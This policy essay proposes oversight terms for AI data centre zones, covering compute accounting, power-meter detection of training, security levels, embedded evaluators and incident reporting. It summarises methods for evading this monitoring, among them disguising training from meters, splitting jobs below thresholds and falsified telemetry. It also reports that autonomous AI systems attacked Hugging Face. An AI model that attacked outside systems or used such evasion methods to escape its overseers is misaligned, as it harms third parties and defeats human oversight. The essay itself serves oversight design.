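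The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March would let the Commerce Department choose between several mechanisms, including location signals and on-site audits, and give it up to a year to require one. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that the bill calls only for "periodic" audits, so a smuggler with advance notice could move the evidence. Rehman has no legal training, but the objection is sound, and a zone's lease could guarantee unannounced visits whatever Congress decides. The bill also covers only chips sent abroad, so it would not apply to a campus in Texas.

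### Who is the customer?

In 2024 Lennart Heim and colleagues proposed that cloud providers act as intermediaries between governments and AI developers, serving as "record keepers, verifiers, and, in some cases, even enforcers" (quoted in Rahman and Tajdari, 2026, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*). Heim and colleagues considered it highly feasible to use the records that providers already keep for billing, but thought providers couldn't yet verify a workload in detail without looking at the customer's code or data.

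A provider can estimate how much computing a customer has done without inspecting the customer's workloads. Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim for providers to count each customer's chip-hours and give a warning at set fractions of a legal threshold. An H100 working at 40 per cent of its theoretical speed performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 70 million chip-hours. A warning at one tenth of that total would come after a customer had used 10,000 H100s for roughly a month.

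A customer could avoid the warning by splitting the work into smaller jobs. Ansari cites a calculation that the training of BLOOM, an open language model, could have been disguised as 58 separate jobs of 10²² FLOP each. To detect this, someone has to add up the chip-hours that all providers supply to customers with the same ultimate owner. A zone authority could do this only for its own sites.

### Has somebody trained a large model?

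Belfield would start by requiring developers to notify the government before a frontier training run. Later, developers might also have to submit a safety case, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, as nuclear plant operators already do. Neither requirement helps if a developer doesn't report a run, so officials need another way to notice large ones.

An electricity meter may be enough to detect whether a site is training AI models. During training, thousands of chips compute together and then exchange their results, about once a second, and the site's power use rises and falls with each step. Chips that answer users' questions have no shared rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method for tracking this rhythm even when it speeds up or slows down. In simulations where the operator did not try to hide training, the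 method detected at least 96 per cent of training runs from five minutes of readings, with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate.

Kimpson and colleagues then tested eight ways to hide training from the meter. The most effective was to vary the work in each step drastically, which concealed training in up to 73 per cent of the five-minute periods. Over a whole day, the meter still detected at least 87 per cent of these runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent. This method also made the model learn less efficiently, and in small-scale tests the operator needed 93 to 267 per cent more computing to get the same result.

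At that false-alarm rate, an inspectorate that checked ten sites every day would investigate three or four false alarms a year. The real number could be higher, because the power data were simulated and other work with a regular cycle can also trigger the alarm. Data centres also have reasons to smooth out these power swings for the grid's sake, and batteries between the chips and the meter might hide the regular pattern. Someone should test the method at a working data centre before a regulator relies on it.

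Readings from individual chips give more detail. Rahman and Tajdari used measurements that Nvidia chips already produce, such as power, temperature and memory use, from 1,404 runs on nine kinds of chip. Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2 per cent accuracy overall, but only 43 to 87 per cent for the hardest disguised workloads. Suppose a provider has 1,000 jobs declared as something other than training, and ten of them are training. At the study's overall error rates, the classifier would probably flag all ten, along with about 30 correctly declared jobs. Because most flagged jobs would be correctly declared, a flag would justify asking for the logs but would be a poor reason to cut anyone off.

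A provider can trust these readings when it monitors a tenant, but a regulator monitoring the provider can't, because the provider controls the machines and could falsify the figures. Rahman and Tajdari say that preventing this would take tamper-resistant hardware. An external sensor avoids the problem. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the power draw of a single Nvidia H200 and identified the type of work with 97 per cent accuracy. They have not shown that the method works for a hall full of chips. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses similar measurements to check whether a chip is doing what its owner declared.

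A secure counter on each chip would measure training more directly. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop one, and another four years to get it into enough data centres. If they started now, they would finish in mid-2032 at the earliest, about when a campus opening in 2028 would be replacing its first chips.

Even perfect figures for large training runs would leave gaps. Adapting an existing model to a new purpose typically takes less than 1 per cent of the computing used to train it. A developer can also use a large unreleased model to teach a smaller one that stays below the threshold, and models can become more capable after training when given more computing for each answer. *Beyond Training* (2026) assesses 20 ways to oversee models in use. Tracking which region or data centre served a request is already possible, but a hardware-backed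 certificate for each answer still needs research.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND's scale, published in 2024, describes security by the attackers that a developer could probably stop from stealing its model weights:

- Level 1 stops amateurs.
- Level 2 stops professional hackers looking for easy targets.
- Level 3 stops criminal syndicates and insiders.
- Level 4 stops most standard operations by the leading state hacking organisations.
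- Level 5 stops most of those organisations' top-priority operations.

In September 2024 Belfield wrote that no company met level 3. Companies may have improved since, but a zone that demanded level 4 from the day it opened might get no tenants.

Officials have to test a site's security level by hiring people to attack it, because no instrument can measure it. The result depends on how skilled the attackers are and how recent the test is. For the highest levels, the testers would probably need help from intelligence agencies. The cost of the security is also hard to predict, but if it reduced output by 4 per cent, the owner of a 500-megawatt site would lose about $240 million a year. A zone can limit this cost by requiring the higher levels only in halls where developers train or store frontier models, since halls used for work such as recommending videos don't need them.

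### Reporting incidents and stopping work

Operators are best placed to report stolen chips, intrusions and undeclared training. Developers need to report models that act outside their limits, because the harm may appear far from the data centre. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An inspector in the building running those systems might have seen nothing unusual. Companies have an obvious reason to hide incidents, so hiding one should carry a larger penalty than the incident itself.

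In a serious incident, an authority may want the work to stop. Cloud providers already suspend customers' accounts, so the authority could order an operator to halt one job without new technology. Researchers have also designed chips that need a regular digital licence and fall to 1 per cent of their normal performance when it expires. This method would work even if the operator refused to cooperate, but it needs more research, and many countries would object to letting a foreign government switch off their computers.

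Stopping the machines doesn't recover a model that someone has already copied to another site, so the authority would need to contact the developer as well as the operator.

### Inspecting a company or a building

Two AI companies have recently let outside evaluators into their offices. One of them, Anthropic, explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it gave "employee-like" access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment and workspace. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic can't veto the evaluators' reports but can require redactions.

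Those redactions can be extensive. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR could still list the important evidence it had to leave out.

OpenAI's arrangements, announced in November, are narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Transluce will have six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and bars Transluce from publishing results about internal-only models. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes this access as "not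 comparable" to an employee's. It also says Transluce isn't taking payment and will give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). They can't publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently (Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

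All of this access is voluntary. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic socially and has only authority that Anthropic could revoke. A zone could solve the last problem by making access a condition of the lease, but access to a data centre reveals different things from access to a developer.

| | Inspector in the data centre | Evaluator at the developer |
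|---|---|---|
| Can see | Chips, power use, customers' chip-hours, physical security | Training plans, test results, unreleased models |
| Can't see | What a model is able to do, or work at other sites | Other customers in the same building, or missing chips |
| Can establish | Whether the site matches its declarations | Whether the developer understands and controls its models |

A regulator needs access to both the model and the data centre, and a way to compare the findings. METR's team at Anthropic, for example, could study a model that Anthropic trained at SpaceX's Colossus 1 in Memphis without learning whether SpaceX had moved any chips. An inspector in Memphis could count every chip but would learn nothing about how the model behaves. If the developer reports a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP and the data centre's records show enough chip-hours for three times as much, the two inspectors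 should discuss the discrepancy.

Attackers would also target inspectors. METR had two security incidents in 2026, and in one, attackers stole a key for using public models. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information. A zone inspectorate would hold customer lists and reports of security weaknesses for several sites, so it should keep the most sensitive records on secure machines at each campus.

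### A short set of terms

The numbers in this draft are illustrative, and a government would need to adjust them after a trial.

1. **Register.** The operator records every AI chip before switching it on and reports changes within a week.
2. **Customers.** The operator identifies the ultimate owner of anyone using more than 1 per cent of the site's computing, makes resellers do the same, and reports these customers' chip-hours monthly.
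3. **Training.** A developer using the site gives 30 days' notice of any run above 10²⁶ FLOP, names every other site involved and reports the final total.
4. **Security.** Halls that hold frontier models meet RAND's level 3 at opening and level 4 after the first major chip replacement.
5. **Incidents.** The operator and developers report serious incidents within 72 hours.
6. **Inspection.** Inspectors may enter at any time, install a power meter on each hall and read usage logs, which the operator keeps for two years.
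7. **Suspension.** The authority may halt a specific job for up to 14 days. The customer can appeal to a judge within three days, and essential public services keep running.
8. **Upgrades and penalties.** The operator needs approval to raise computing capacity by more than 10 per cent, and posts a bond that the authority can draw on for fines.

The operator would have to put terms 3 and 5 into its contracts with developers. Another agency should evaluate the models, using the notice in term 3 to decide when to start.

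### One tenant, from application to breach

Suppose a company applies to build a 500-megawatt campus on public land in 2027. It doesn't yet know which chips it will buy, so the zone authority approves the building, the security design and the terms of the lease. The company posts a $250 million bond, and construction starts within months.

In 2029 the operator installs 208,000 GB200s and asks for permission to switch them on. Inspectors check 300 at random, find them all and approve the site two weeks later. An AI developer rents most of the machines, and smaller customers rent the rest.

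The developer soon gives notice of a run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, half of it at this campus and half at one abroad. It plans to use 60 per cent of the campus's chips for 14 days. At 40 per cent of their theoretical speed, those chips would perform about 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations, which matches the half planned for this campus. The operator's logs later show 42 million chip-hours, as the plan implied. The authority can't check the foreign half, so it asks the regulator in that country for the equivalent figure.

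In 2033 the operator wants to replace the chips with ones that do three times as much computing for the same electricity. The whole campus could then reach 10²⁶ FLOP in under two days instead of five and a half. Under term 8, the authority can use this upgrade to require level 4 security and chips that support location checks. The authority also reviews the 10²⁶ threshold, which by then may cover many routine jobs.

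A year later, the meter on one hall records a pattern typical of model training. The hall has a fifth of the site's computing power, and its customer, a reseller, has declared that it only runs finished models for users. A single meter for the whole campus might have missed the pattern. Kimpson and colleagues simulated a site where one job used 90 per cent of the computing power, and a job a fifth that size would be harder to detect.

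The inspectors ask for the logs and find that one of the reseller's clients has been training a model for three days. At its current rate, the training run would pass 10²⁶ FLOP after about nine days. The authority halts that job and leaves the rest of the campus running. At ordinary rents, halting the job for two weeks costs about $46 million, compared with $230 million for closing the whole site.

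The client turns out to be a drug company that didn't know it had to give notice. The authority lets it restart the run once it gives notice, and fines the operator $5 million from the bond for failing to make the reseller identify its clients. The authority could have refused the next upgrade or ended the lease if the logs had shown that the operator knew about the run and hid it. If the client had finished in two days and copied the model abroad, the authority could still have punished the operator, but would have had to ask another government to find the model.

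### Which terms need a zone?

Most of these terms would work better as national law. The register, customer checks, training notices and incident reports are useful mainly because officials can combine them across sites.

A national rule should set its threshold in computing capacity instead of megawatts, because chips keep getting more efficient. One reasonable level is 10¹⁹ operations per second, a tenth of the threshold for clusters in Executive Order 14110. That is about 10,000 H100s, which need 14 megawatts and would take around 290 days to perform 10²⁶ FLOP. Small sites would have to have lighter duties. A 14-megawatt site might earn $170 million a year in rent, so a $10 million compliance team would cost 6 per cent of revenue. The site could probably manage a register and a monthly total of each large customer's chip-hours.

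A zone is more useful for terms that depend on the site or that nobody has tried. As landlord, the government can add surprise inspections without a new law. Several campuses in one place can share guards, security testers and a resident team of inspectors. A zone is also a good place to test whether hall meters work on real data centres and how many false alarms they cause. The upgrade review could begin there too, although large sites outside zones can also triple their computing capacity without using more electricity.

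### Privacy, trade secrets and building elsewhere

None of the eight terms requires officials to read customers' data. Chip-hours and power readings show how much someone computed, and the 1 per cent rule leaves out most small customers. But a government could still abuse a list of who rents large amounts of computing by checking it for newspapers or opposition groups. The law should limit the list's use to a few stated purposes and let an independent body see who has consulted it.

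Trade secrets are harder to protect. Anthropic describes information about its computing and training as commercially sensitive, and term 3 requires that information. Even a sensor could reveal too much. Rahman and Tajdari cite an experiment in which magnetic signals from a chip's power cables revealed the structure of the neural network running on it. A slow meter on a whole hall should reveal far less than a fast probe on each chip, so inspectors ought to start with the meter and use probes only when they have a specific suspicion.

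The compliance team and six inspectors would cost about $13 million a year, too little to drive many companies out of a zone that saved them six months. Level 4 security could use up the whole benefit of opening early, so a government that wants it will probably have to require it everywhere or help pay for it.

But a company with something to hide might give up the faster permit to avoid inspectors, however little the inspections cost.
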